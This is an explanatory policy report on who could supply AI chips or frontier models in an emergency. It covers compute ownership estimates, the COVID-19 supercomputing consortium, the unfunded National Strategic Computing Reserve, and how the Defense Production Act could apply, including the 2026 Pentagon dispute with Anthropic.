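# Who can supply emergency access to frontier AI compute or models in a crisis

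## What emergency access means and who holds the supply

Emergency access to AI is the supply, within days or a few weeks, of advanced chips or a leading AI model to an organisation that suddenly needs them and cannot get them by ordinary purchase. The chips are part of compute, which also includes the data centres and electric power used to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and in late 2026 the strongest come from a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An organisation that asks for a frontier model in a crisis has no time to train one, so it is asking for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

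A capability shock is a sudden jump in what AI can do that creates an urgent need for access. Suppose a developer finishes a model that finds exploitable software flaws far better than any earlier model. Hospitals, banks and power companies would want that model, or one equally good, to repair their systems before an attacker with a similar tool exploits the flaws. Their existing tools would still work as before but would no longer be enough. Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described such a jump in a letter to the leaders of the US Congress. He wrote that, from one model generation to the next, the company saw a sharp rise in the ability of frontier systems both to threaten critical infrastructure and to defend it.

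A market shock is a sudden loss of compute, or a surge in demand for it, that leaves users without capacity. Suppose an earthquake stops the chip factories in Taiwan. Cloud companies stop receiving new servers and reserve their existing ones for their largest customers, so a hospital group that uses AI to read scans cannot renew its contract. Some countries are more exposed to such shocks than others. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by a research group that tracks chips and models, puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States.

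Capability shocks and market shocks need different remedies. After a capability shock, people often lack permission to use a model, which its developer can grant. In a market shock they lack hardware, so permission alone isn't enough. A capability shock can also lead to a market shock, when a much better model appears and many people want to run it at once. Something like this happened more slowly in early 2026, when demand for coding models rose steeply and the price of an hour on an AI chip went up by about 30 percent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

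### Chips and permission are different needs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts chips with the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can prevent other people from using them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and therefore hard to restrict. In an emergency, every chip lent reduces somebody's supply, because a chip that is busy with one user's work cannot do another's. A model is a file that its developer can run in many copies, so adding a user does not use up the model itself.

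Developers keep most frontier models closed. They hold the parameters, the numbers produced by training, on servers that they or a cloud partner control, and customers send requests over a network. An organisation therefore needs the developer's consent to run a closed model, even if it has plenty of the best chips. Even with a signed licence, chips must be available somewhere to run the model.

Often one company controls a model and another controls the chips that run it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer other developers' models to their cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may have no operational control over the chips used for this. A developer without that control can approve an urgent request and still be unable to add capacity for it. Epoch AI estimates that counting the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models might raise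 OpenAI's total by around a quarter.

Anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight model without a company's consent, because its developer has published the parameters, and no company can withdraw it in the middle of a crisis. However, open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A model that old may work well enough in a market shock, but it is a poor substitute in a capability shock, where the latest six months of progress created the need. Because attackers can also run open-weight models, the lag roughly indicates how long a head start defenders can gain from early access to a closed model.

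### Who holds the supply

Nearly all the figures on this subject come from Epoch AI, which infers them from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and the power capacity of data centres. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by comparing peak speeds at one type of calculation. It estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, the latest date for which ownership shares are available.

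| Owner, end of 2025 | Approximate share of all AI compute sold |
|---|---|
| Google | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together | 46% |
| Chinese companies, leaving out smuggled chips | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 3% |
| Everyone else | 17% |

The top two rows are the five hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centre fleets. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. (The shares for CoreWeave, xAI and everyone else are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates.) All five except Meta rent compute to outsiders (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026), so a request for many chips at short notice will usually end up with one of the other four.

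CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, the industry's term for a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI chips. Epoch AI estimates its stock at about 852,000 H100-equivalents. There are dozens of other neoclouds, including Lambda, Nebius and Nscale, and they probably own much of what the table assigns to everyone else. Their capacity is less independent of the giants than it looks, because Microsoft rents some of it and sublets it to its own customers.

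AI developers mostly rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, though CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* quotes the chip company Broadcom as expecting both to run their own data centres in the long term. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute in use at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: OpenAI 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory just under 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The medians total about 6.1 million, out of perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents running at the time. Well over half of the world's working AI compute was therefore being used for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements, running open-weight models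 or generating video.

Chip makers hold stock, but little of it is uncommitted, so in an emergency they can mainly offer a buyer a better place in the queue. Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025 was worth $21 billion, about 30 percent of a quarter's sales. In October 2025, Nvidia had reported expected orders worth $500 billion for its two newest chip families over 2025 and 2026, according to the think tank IFP.

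Public supercomputing centres are no longer among the largest holders of AI compute. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* shows that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. In May 2025 the most powerful known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's largest cluster. Governments outside the United States are sponsoring new capacity under the label of sovereign AI, and CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that more infrastructure projects were announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Such projects accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states appear to own most of them.

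A government's stronger asset is its legal authority over the companies and data centres on its territory. Of all the AI compute sold since 2022, 72 percent has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The US government therefore has legal authority over far more chips than any other government.

The totals for the end of 2025 are already far too low. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of everything sold worldwide up to the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, up from a reported $3 billion or so in the first. The ownership shares probably change more slowly than the totals, so they are the safer guide.

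### Four ways to provide access at short notice

Using idle capacity is the easiest way to provide emergency access, but it is seldom available. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, and a single chip costs $30,000 to $40,000 or more, so owners lose money on every chip that sits unused. In Epoch AI's interpretation, CoreWeave times its purchases so that chips arrive shortly before there is power to run them. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold 4 million more H100-equivalents than were probably running, but these were not a reserve either, because the chips were on their way to data centres or waiting to be connected.

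A supplier can also displace current users from chips that are already powered and working. A cloud company that cuts off a paying customer breaks a contract and damages its reputation. It can postpone its own work with much less trouble, and so can a developer. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about equally between serving users and research, which suggests that it could have freed several hundred thousand H100-equivalents by pausing experiments, without cutting off any customers. The pause would have delayed its next model, which is a serious setback in a race between developers.

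A third possibility is to draw on capacity reserved in advance. Lehane asks Congress for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators under government control, and compares it with the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Lehane's example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research because the machine was already there when the model became available. OpenAI would gain from such a reserve, since its models would run on it. The comparison with oil is weak in one respect, because chips, unlike stored oil, quickly become outdated. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch AI's modelled estimate that one Nvidia GB300 chip does as much inference for AI agents as eight older H200s. A test with a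 real model reached only about half of the GB300's calculated throughput, so the true advantage may be smaller. A reserve left untouched for a few years would be worth a fraction of what it cost, and Lehane acknowledges this by asking for capacity that is "refreshable". It is therefore sensible to keep reserved chips busy with work that can wait. Using the reserve would then mean displacing users who had agreed to this beforehand.

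Finally, a developer can let a new user access a model that is already running. The developer opens an account or lifts a restriction, and the new user's requests run on the same servers as everyone else's. This is by far the fastest way to supply a few hundred organisations with modest needs. It becomes harder as the requests grow, because at some volume they need dedicated chips. It does not work for a user whose data may not leave its own network, because that user needs a copy of the model on separate hardware and must find the chips to run it.

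### Where the time goes

Time to access is the time from the decision to seek help to the first useful work on the supplied chips or model. Six steps can take up that time. The supplier has to decide whether to help and on what terms. The two sides need a contract, or a government needs a law that lets it compel the supplier. Someone has to find the capacity. If the model is restricted, its developer or a government has to vet the user by checking who it is and what it intends to do. Technicians have to install the hardware or load the model onto the user's existing hardware. Finally, the user needs staff who know how to use the model.

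Installation is the step with the best public evidence. In May 2025, CoreWeave said it took about three months from receiving hardware to earning income from it. By the end of that year, it said this took weeks, and Epoch AI assumes about five weeks. These figures apply only when the building is finished and has electricity; otherwise, the wait is far longer.

How the steps combine matters as much as how long each one takes. For example, a water utility might want a restricted model on chips reserved for its own use. The utility and its numbers are invented, but the cases in later sections are real.

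| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Supplier's decision | 2 |
| Contract | 5 |
| Finding capacity | 3 |
| Vetting | 10 |
| Installation | 14 |
| Training staff | 6 |

If the six steps run one after another, the utility waits 2 + 5 + 3 + 10 + 14 + 6 = 40 days. If all six could start at once, it would wait 14 days, the length of the slowest step. The real wait falls between the two because some steps depend on others. The supplier must agree before any other step begins, and the chips must be found before technicians can install them. If everything else runs in parallel, the wait is 2 days for the decision, 3 to find the chips, and 14 to install them, or 19 days in all.

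If the developer cuts its vetting from ten days to one, the process takes 31 days instead of 40 when the steps run in sequence. When they run in parallel, it still takes 19 days, because vetting wasn't causing the delay. If the utility instead accepts a model already running on the developer's servers, it no longer has to wait for capacity or installation, and the wait falls to 2 + 10 = 12 days. Vetting is then the slowest step, so cutting it to one day reduces the wait to 8 days, and staff training becomes the longest step. A utility that had signed its contract, passed the vetting and trained its staff before the crisis would wait only the two days the supplier needs to make its decision.

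## The COVID-19 computing consortium and the reserve that was planned after it

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium was a volunteer pool of supercomputers that American agencies, companies and universities set up in March 2020. Its members gave researchers studying the coronavirus free time on their machines. The first research project started nine days after the idea reached the White House, partly because the suppliers signed no contracts with each other. Many projects simulated molecules, air flows or epidemics and did not need a large AI model, but the researchers needed scarce hardware sooner than they could buy it through normal purchasing. The US government later planned a permanent version of the pool, the National Strategic Computing Reserve.

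### From first call to first project

By early March 2020, several owners of large computers were already helping coronavirus researchers through separate programmes. On March 5 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, invited these researchers to apply for time on its supercomputers. Google was offering $20 million in cloud credits through a Harvard institute, and Microsoft and Amazon had their own programmes. A biologist who needed a supercomputer had to find out who was offering what and apply to each owner.

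*The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), written by people who helped to run the consortium, describes how these efforts came together. Staff at IBM began exploring a joint effort on March 11. Over the following weekend they proposed it to the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which operated the two most powerful supercomputers in the world. On March 17 Dario Gil, the director of IBM Research, took it to Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer, at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios assigned one of his staff to build the consortium with IBM and brought in the leadership of the Department of Energy.

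The NSF contributed an online application system that the others could hardly have built in a week. XSEDE, an NSF project that allocated time on academic supercomputers, already used the system to handle nearly 2,000 requests a year. By Sunday, March 22, XSEDE's staff had set up a version for the consortium, with instructions for applicants and criteria for reviewers. The president announced the consortium the same day, and its website opened on March 23. The first proposal arrived on March 24, and the first project started on March 26.

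The suppliers relied on a short statement of intent, in which each agreed to provide its machines and expertise for free, to take part at its own risk without liability to the others, and not to try to influence or restrict the others. Besides the four organisers, the founding members were NASA, two universities (MIT and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute) and four companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise).

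### How a project got its machine

A research team submitted one proposal through one website, whichever machine it hoped to use. A committee of scientists then judged the proposal on five criteria:

- its potential benefit for the response to COVID-19
- the feasibility of the technical approach
- the need for high-performance computing, meaning supercomputers or similarly large systems
- the team's experience with such systems
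- the amount of computing it would require

Proposals that passed went to a second committee of people from the organisations that supplied the computers. Applicants could ask for a particular machine, such as one they had used before, and the committee either granted the request or found a suitable alternative. The team then applied for an account with the machine's owner, which was the only step at which anyone signed an agreement. The owners' staff moved these applications to the front of the queue, so this step typically took a day or two, though the organisers had expected it to be slow.

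Experts from the member organisations helped the teams use the machines. Nine affiliated organisations, mostly software companies, offered further support so that projects could start quickly and run efficiently.

Brase and colleagues give no average for the whole path from proposal to first run. The two days that the first project took may be unusually short, since the reviewers had no backlog yet. Their other figures show how the consortium grew:

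| Date | Size of the consortium |
|---|---|
| Late March 2020 | Over 300 petaflops of computing capacity |
| April 15, 2020 | 50 proposals received |
| May 9, 2020 | 100 proposals received |
| Within several months of the launch | 43 members, over 600 petaflops, over 50,000 GPUs |
| November 2021 | Over 115 projects supported |
| March 2022 | Over 200 proposals reviewed |

A petaflop is a thousand million million calculations per second, and GPUs are the type of chip that most AI models also run on. The capacity figures describe the full size of the machines on which members offered time, but members lent only part of that capacity. If every owner had lent 5 percent, for example, the pool of 600 petaflops would have delivered 30. The real proportion is unknown because the consortium had no common system for recording use. The organisers later regretted this, partly because such a system would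 have made it easier to match projects to machines.

### What the projects achieved

Some projects had practical results. A team at Duke University used Microsoft's cloud to simulate air flow through a ventilator shared by several patients, and then applied for emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used the Summit supercomputer and Google's cloud to identify three approved drug compounds that inhibited the live virus. Two of these were in clinical trials by the time Brase and colleagues wrote. A group in San Diego published forecasts of hospital and intensive-care beds for each county on the California health department's website. The consortium's projects had together produced over 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of 2021.

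It is hard to tell how much of this depended on the consortium, because there is no comparison group. Several of its members had opened their machines to coronavirus research before it existed, and some of the same teams would presumably have found a supercomputer anyway, though probably later. The record does show that work can start within days through a single point of entry when the suppliers are willing.

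Brase and colleagues call the consortium's direct effect on the pandemic "mixed". Basic science and early drug research did well because researchers in those fields already knew how to use supercomputers. Patient-care projects, which had the most direct route to saving lives, were less successful. The organisers suggest that those teams had less experience with large machines, struggled to obtain patient data and lacked links to hospitals and emergency services, so free computing time solved only one of their problems.

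The consortium also accepted only open work that researchers could publish. Its members had no formal agreement, and the pool mixed public and private machines, so the consortium had no common rules on who would own a valuable result or how to protect a company's secrets. The organisers think this probably made it less useful to companies developing treatments.

They draw four lessons from these difficulties. A future effort should have permanent staff to receive proposals, review them and arrange access, because this took far more time than the volunteers could easily spare. It should negotiate agreements in advance with bodies such as the National Institutes of Health and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which have the data and the contacts with front-line responders. Government supercomputers should be authorised beforehand for emergency use. A light set of rules on intellectual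 property would allow companies to do confidential work. The water utility in the earlier example could have made similar preparations before its crisis, and all four are cheap compared with hardware.

### The 2021 plan for a standing reserve

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) is the blueprint for a permanent successor to the consortium. The council coordinates science policy across the federal government, and several of the consortium's organisers helped write the document. It mainly compares the reserve with the United States Merchant Marine, whose civilian ships and sailors can be put to use in wartime. It also mentions the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which private airlines commit aircraft for the military to use in a crisis. The air fleet is a better model for computers than the petroleum reserve in Lehane's letter, because the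 aircraft stay in daily use until the military needs them.

A new program office would run the reserve and write criteria in advance for the kinds of crisis in which computing could help, such as a hurricane or a pandemic. When a crisis met the criteria, the office would start the activation, and a separate federal body would have to approve it. The office could also ask that body to activate the reserve for a crisis nobody had planned for. The council recommended at least one exercise a year but set no time limit for the approval. In a fast-moving emergency, a few days' delay in approval could cancel out the time saved by the rest of the preparation.

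The council listed options for funding the reserve but did not choose between them. When an agency bought a new supercomputer, the government could pay to add and run extra capacity if the agency committed a much larger share of the machine to the reserve in an emergency. Based on experience at agencies with similar arrangements, the council put the necessary margin at 20 percent. The government could also reimburse commercial cloud companies for what they supplied.

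This margin would reduce the displacement of ordinary users but would not prevent it. Suppose an agency needs 100 units of computing and receives money for 120, all of which its scientists use in normal times. If the reserve takes half the machine in an emergency, 60 units remain for users who need 100. (These numbers are invented, except for the 20 percent margin.) The blueprint has no rules for whose work stops, how much notice those users get or whether a running job may finish first. It does make the program office responsible for managing the return to normal operations.

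The council acknowledged that the consortium's work in 2020 delayed other research projects and put a heavy load on the staff involved, with possible harm to the country's long-term competitiveness. Before drafting the blueprint, the government asked for public comments and received seven responses. In one, Hewlett Packard Enterprise argued that a member of the reserve should not be free to refuse when its machine matched an identified need. It also warned that this could interfere with members' regular missions, and that a crisis might knock out the reserve's own computers.

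The council estimated that the program office would cost $2 million a year and a shared software platform another $2 million. The extra hardware would cost much more. In *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, a budget request for fiscal year 2025, the National Science Foundation sought $175 million for its advanced computing systems and services. A 20 percent margin on that sum would be $35 million a year for that agency alone.

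The blueprint is also inconsistent about secrecy. The council wrote that the reserve should serve cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure and defence, as well as open, fundamental research. Yet the blueprint's description of users requires every proposal to include a plan for releasing the data and code to the public, which a power company looking for weaknesses in its own control systems could not accept.

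### A gas spill and a volcano

On August 21, 2024, the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington, held a tabletop exercise on the reserve, in which participants talked through an imagined crisis without moving any real resources. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes its design and results. Twenty experts took part, most from federal agencies and national laboratories and a few from universities. The sponsor wanted to hear from government first, so the private companies that had supplied part of the 2020 pool were absent.

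In the morning the experts considered a spill of liquefied natural gas in the Chesapeake Bay, larger than any before it, which made its effects hard to predict. In the afternoon they considered an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State, first one week after it and then six months after. For each disaster they moved in groups between four charts and wrote down what resources their agencies had, who might need them, how to rank competing requests, and which laws would allow an agency to help. They then discussed what each agency would need from the others. Finally, each person named a step that would bring the reserve 15 percent closer to working.

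The experts could not agree on what the reserve was for. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, too many for the reserve to help with all of them, but if it responded only to crises as severe as COVID-19, it would sit idle for years. The experts also disagreed on whether it should support research, such as predicting how volcanic ash would affect the global atmosphere, or operations, such as planning evacuation routes. That choice affects almost everything else about the reserve, because a researcher can wait days for a result, while an evacuation planner may have only hours.

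The main obstacle they identified was legal authority. Cohen and Patel report that agencies can solve technical problems between them fairly quickly with effort and attention. But even during a crisis, an agency can need months to get permission to join the reserve or share its resources, and may need new legislation or a presidential order. Participants from agencies that must publish their data expected trouble working with agencies or companies that must keep data private.

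Federal agencies did join within a week in March 2020, but the consortium asked much less of them. They lent research machines to researchers for publishable work, which was close to what they did every day, and the urgency was extraordinary. The participants noted that the consortium had run on volunteers in an exceptional situation, and that a permanent reserve might not find the same enthusiasm.

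The exercise is weak evidence about how a reserve would perform. Nobody submitted a job or tried to open an account, and only six of the invited experts returned the questionnaire the institute sent beforehand. The exercise is useful mainly for its finding on authority, because people from the agencies concerned were describing their own constraints.

### What became of the reserve

The reserve got as far as a pilot office. In a July 2022 talk, Manish Parashar, an NSF official who had helped to found the consortium, still listed exercises, workshops and detailed work on governance and incentives as next steps (Parashar (2022), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve (NSCR)*). Ann Schwartz became the pilot office's first program manager in November 2023 (Hunter (2023), in *CCC's Ann Schwartz Embarks on New Journey at The White House*). Her task was to plan the structures and procedures of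 the real office. She has since left for a post with the State of Maryland.

Cohen and Patel described the reserve in December 2024 as "not yet an operational entity". Three months later, the pilot office's parent programme and two agencies hosted a workshop on using computers to support decisions in emergencies. The *DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025) still found a "clear need to create and establish" the reserve. The organisers recommended exercises twice a year and a new coordinating body. They also wanted the government to buy core equipment for the reserve, which would make it less dependent on what members could lend.

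There is no public sign that this has happened. The website of NITRD, the federal computing research programme that houses the pilot office, calls it "an initiative to envision a pathway" to rapid access and lists no activity after the March 2025 workshop. The NSF's budget request for 2025 does not list the reserve among the directorate's major investments. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May 2026, does not include it in its programme descriptions. As far as public documents show, the government paid for planning, one exercise and one workshop, but has never funded or activated the reserve itself.

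A later programme, the National AI Research Resource, was more successful. It provides shared computing for researchers, and the NSF modelled its quick launch on the consortium. Government Executive (2026) reported in September that the programme is becoming permanent.

### Closed models and fully booked chips

A volunteer pool today would have to rely much more on private companies. In 2020 the government could fill a large part of the pool with its own machines, some of which were the most powerful in the world, but private companies now hold most AI computing capacity. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY 2021–2023 Progress Report on Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (2024) notes that agencies also face growing competition from companies when buying high-end GPUs. The consortium's 50,000 GPUs were all older and slower than an H100, but even if each counted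 as one, they would equal only 0.25% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

Such a pool could still help a few hundred research teams a great deal, but it would be harder to assemble. The owner of an academic supercomputer can postpone a physicist's simulation without breaking a commercial contract, while a cloud company whose chips are fully booked has no such easy option. Companies may donate a small amount of computing for a few weeks out of goodwill, but probably not tens of thousands of chips for months.

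The government could avoid the problem by owning the chips, as the workshop's organisers suggested. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, 50,000 current AI chips would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion, not including buildings or electricity. The blueprint's $4 million a year for an office and a software platform would buy about a hundred chips.

Volunteer pooling is better suited to disasters outside the computing industry than to a market shock within it. The pandemic left the supercomputers intact, so their owners had capacity to lend. If an earthquake stopped chip production in Taiwan, every potential donor would be short of hardware along with the people asking for help.

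Closed models are harder to pool than the computers were in 2020, because only one company can approve the use of a particular model. In 2020 researchers brought their own programs, which could run on many kinds of machine, so the matching committee could choose among dozens of owners and send a project elsewhere if one had no room. Several developers could form a similar pool if their models were about equally good at the task, and users could then turn to whichever had capacity. That is unlikely to help after a capability shock, because the need arises when one model is well ahead of the rest.

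The consortium's review procedure would also need to check whether applicants might misuse what they are given. The published criteria covered scientific merit and competence but not misuse, which was reasonable for simulations of a virus protein. A developer whose model finds exploitable software flaws has to know who the applicants are and what they will do with the results. The applicants must keep those results secret until they have repaired the flaws, because open publication would help attackers. A statement of intent without liability would probably satisfy neither the developer nor the applicants.

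The consortium's approach carries over best to open-weight models. A public supercomputing centre can load one onto its own machines and offer it to approved users without asking the developer, much as consortium members hosted researchers' software. A pool of these models would help mainly in a market shock, because they lag behind closed ones. The consortium's single website, review panel and matching committee would need little change, and their staff could test them in advance.

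None of these arrangements helps if the only possible supplier refuses. The government would then have to offer the company better terms or compel it by law. The experts at the 2024 exercise listed the Defense Production Act among the laws that might help after the simulated eruption of Mount Rainier.

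## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US president broad powers over private industry for national defence. Congress passed it during the Korean War, with steel mills and tank factories in mind. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. It also lets the government force a company to accept a contract, or control who receives a scarce good or service, which the law calls allocation. Federal agencies use the priority power every day but have seldom gone beyond it since the 1950s.

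In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use them. He did not carry out the threat. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic instead, and the company is still fighting that decision in court.

### Priority, compulsion and allocation

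The government gets priority by issuing a rated order, which the supplier must by law fill before its other orders. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) compares this to jumping a queue, because the government gets the same product as everyone else, only sooner. Agencies regularly buy software and IT services this way. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert to contractors from the law firm Haynes Boone, cites a federal audit that counted more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or nearly 1,000 a day.

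A company that receives a rated order for something it already sells normally has to accept it. Lawyers disagree about whether the government can also force a company to supply something it doesn't sell, or to sell on terms it doesn't offer anyone. That disagreement became important in the Anthropic dispute.

Allocation goes further, because the government then decides how a company distributes its goods among all its customers. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, describes three types of allocation order. In a shortage of AI chips, they might look like this:

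- A set-aside would make a cloud company hold back some of its chips, say 5 percent, for rated orders that the government expects to place.
- An allotment would cap the computing available for a particular use, such as generating video.
- A directive would require a specific action, such as serving hospitals before other customers.

Before the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must formally find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting the market enough to cause real hardship. AI chips would probably count as scarce in the current shortage. But the condition mentions only materials, so it is unclear whether it would apply to rented computing time or the use of a model.

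The government rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and in the pandemic it redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. Even so, Rozenshtein described these broader powers in February 2026 as largely untested. The government used allocation again that summer. On July 30 the president made the required finding for minerals recovered from waste, and a week later the Commerce Department published an order requiring American sellers of shredded lithium-ion batteries and tungsten scrap to reserve all of their monthly sales for American buyers for a year. *BIS Imposes Critical Minerals Export Restrictions on Black Mass and Tungsten Waste* (Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department intended to answer requests for exceptions within 14 days.

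The scrap order took effect on August 27, four weeks after the president's finding. The government could presumably move faster in an emergency, but an order on computing would be harder to enforce. Customs officers can stop a container of scrap at the border. To redistribute computing time, officials would need to know what the chips in many private data centres were doing and whose work could wait.

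### Following a rated order for GPU time

Suppose that attackers have begun to exploit flaws in the control software of American water utilities, and that the Department of Homeland Security wants to rent 2,000 GPUs from a cloud company for 30 days (1.44 million GPU-hours) to run a model that finds and repairs such flaws. The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 CFR part 700), the Commerce Department regulation that implements Title I of the Defense Production Act, would govern the request.

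The utilities cannot issue a rated order on their own authority. An agency can issue one if the Commerce Department has delegated that power to it, and the agency can authorise others to do so. A contractor that receives a rated order passes the rating on to its suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order, so the cloud company could claim priority for extra networking equipment. The purpose would also qualify, because a rule change described in the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) added emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure protection to the permitted purposes.

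Rated orders have two levels, DO and DX. A DO order takes precedence over all unrated orders, and a DX order takes precedence over both. The government reserves DX for a few programmes of the highest national priority, so the order for the utilities would probably be a DO. It must give a delivery date, carry a signature and state that it is certified for national defence use. In an emergency the department can set a shorter deadline for the company's reply, but no shorter than the minimum times in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019).

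| Type of rated order | Time allowed to accept or reject |
|---|---|
| DO | 15 days |
| DX | 10 days |
| Emergency order to prepare for an imminent hazard | As little as 12 hours |
| Emergency order after a hazard has occurred | As little as 6 hours |

Since the attacks have already begun, the department could demand an answer within six hours. The order would set the delivery date separately.

The cloud company cannot refuse on the ground that ordinary customers are using its GPUs. If it cannot deliver by the requested date, it has to reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It must also protect rated orders that it accepted earlier at the same or a higher level. Otherwise it may refuse mainly in these situations, unless the Commerce Department directs it to accept:

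- The buyer will not or cannot meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company produces the item or service only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

The exception for a company's own use could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer might rely on it to withhold a model that only its own staff have used. Just after a capability shock, the newest model is likely to be in that position. The exception becomes much weaker if the developer has already sold access to a few outside customers.

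The government has to pay for what it orders. FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* reproduces part of the regulation, which also prohibits a supplier from charging more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or imposing different terms. The department would therefore pay the market rate for the 2,000 GPUs, whereas the members of the COVID-19 consortium lent their machines for free.

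If the company has idle GPUs, it can fill a rated order without taking any from other customers. If it has none, it must take them from unrated customers, even in the middle of their work, but only as many as it needs to deliver on time. The regulation ranks all unrated orders equally, so a hospital could lose its GPUs while a video service keeps its own. The Act removes one of the main obstacles to displacing commercial users by protecting a supplier from liability when it follows a rated order. Displaced customers therefore cannot win damages for the delay.

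A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of $10,000, a year's imprisonment for those responsible, or both, according to SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a chipmaker's guide for its suppliers. The fine is trivial for a large cloud company, but the government can also ask a court to stop the company's other work until it completes the rated orders, which would cost it far more.

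A rated order shortens only some of the steps that delay access. In the earlier example of a water utility that wanted its own chips, installation took 14 of the 19 days. If an emergency order cut the decision to six hours and made chips available at once, the wait would still be a little over 14 days. The order would help much more if the GPUs were already running in a cloud data centre, because the operator could transfer them to the new user.

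An agency could also use a rated order to buy chips outright, which would move it ahead of the buyers in Nvidia's backlog without having to outbid them. But US ratings do not bind factories in Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, and they cannot restart a factory stopped by an earthquake. After a shock like that, the agency would only get chips that would otherwise have gone to other American customers.

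The government is not publicly known to have used Title I to get priority access to commercial AI computing during a crisis, or to obtain a frontier model. Routine ratings have probably covered some GPUs, since so many defence purchases carry them, but agencies do not publish a list of individual orders. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used Title VII of the Act, which lets the government collect information, to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The government has since rescinded that order.

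### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon accepted these limits at the time. In January 2026 Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's two limits conflicted with that wording because they would rule out some uses the Pentagon considered legal.

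On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until Friday to agree to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he said, he would invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to. Amodei refused. Rozenshtein writes that other leading developers had by then reportedly accepted those terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI for classified work as well, which left Anthropic isolated.

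The Pentagon already had a contract for Claude and wanted different conditions of use, not faster service or more capacity. Its legal right to buy an existing service ahead of other customers was not in dispute, but to change the conditions it would have needed the less tested powers in Title I.

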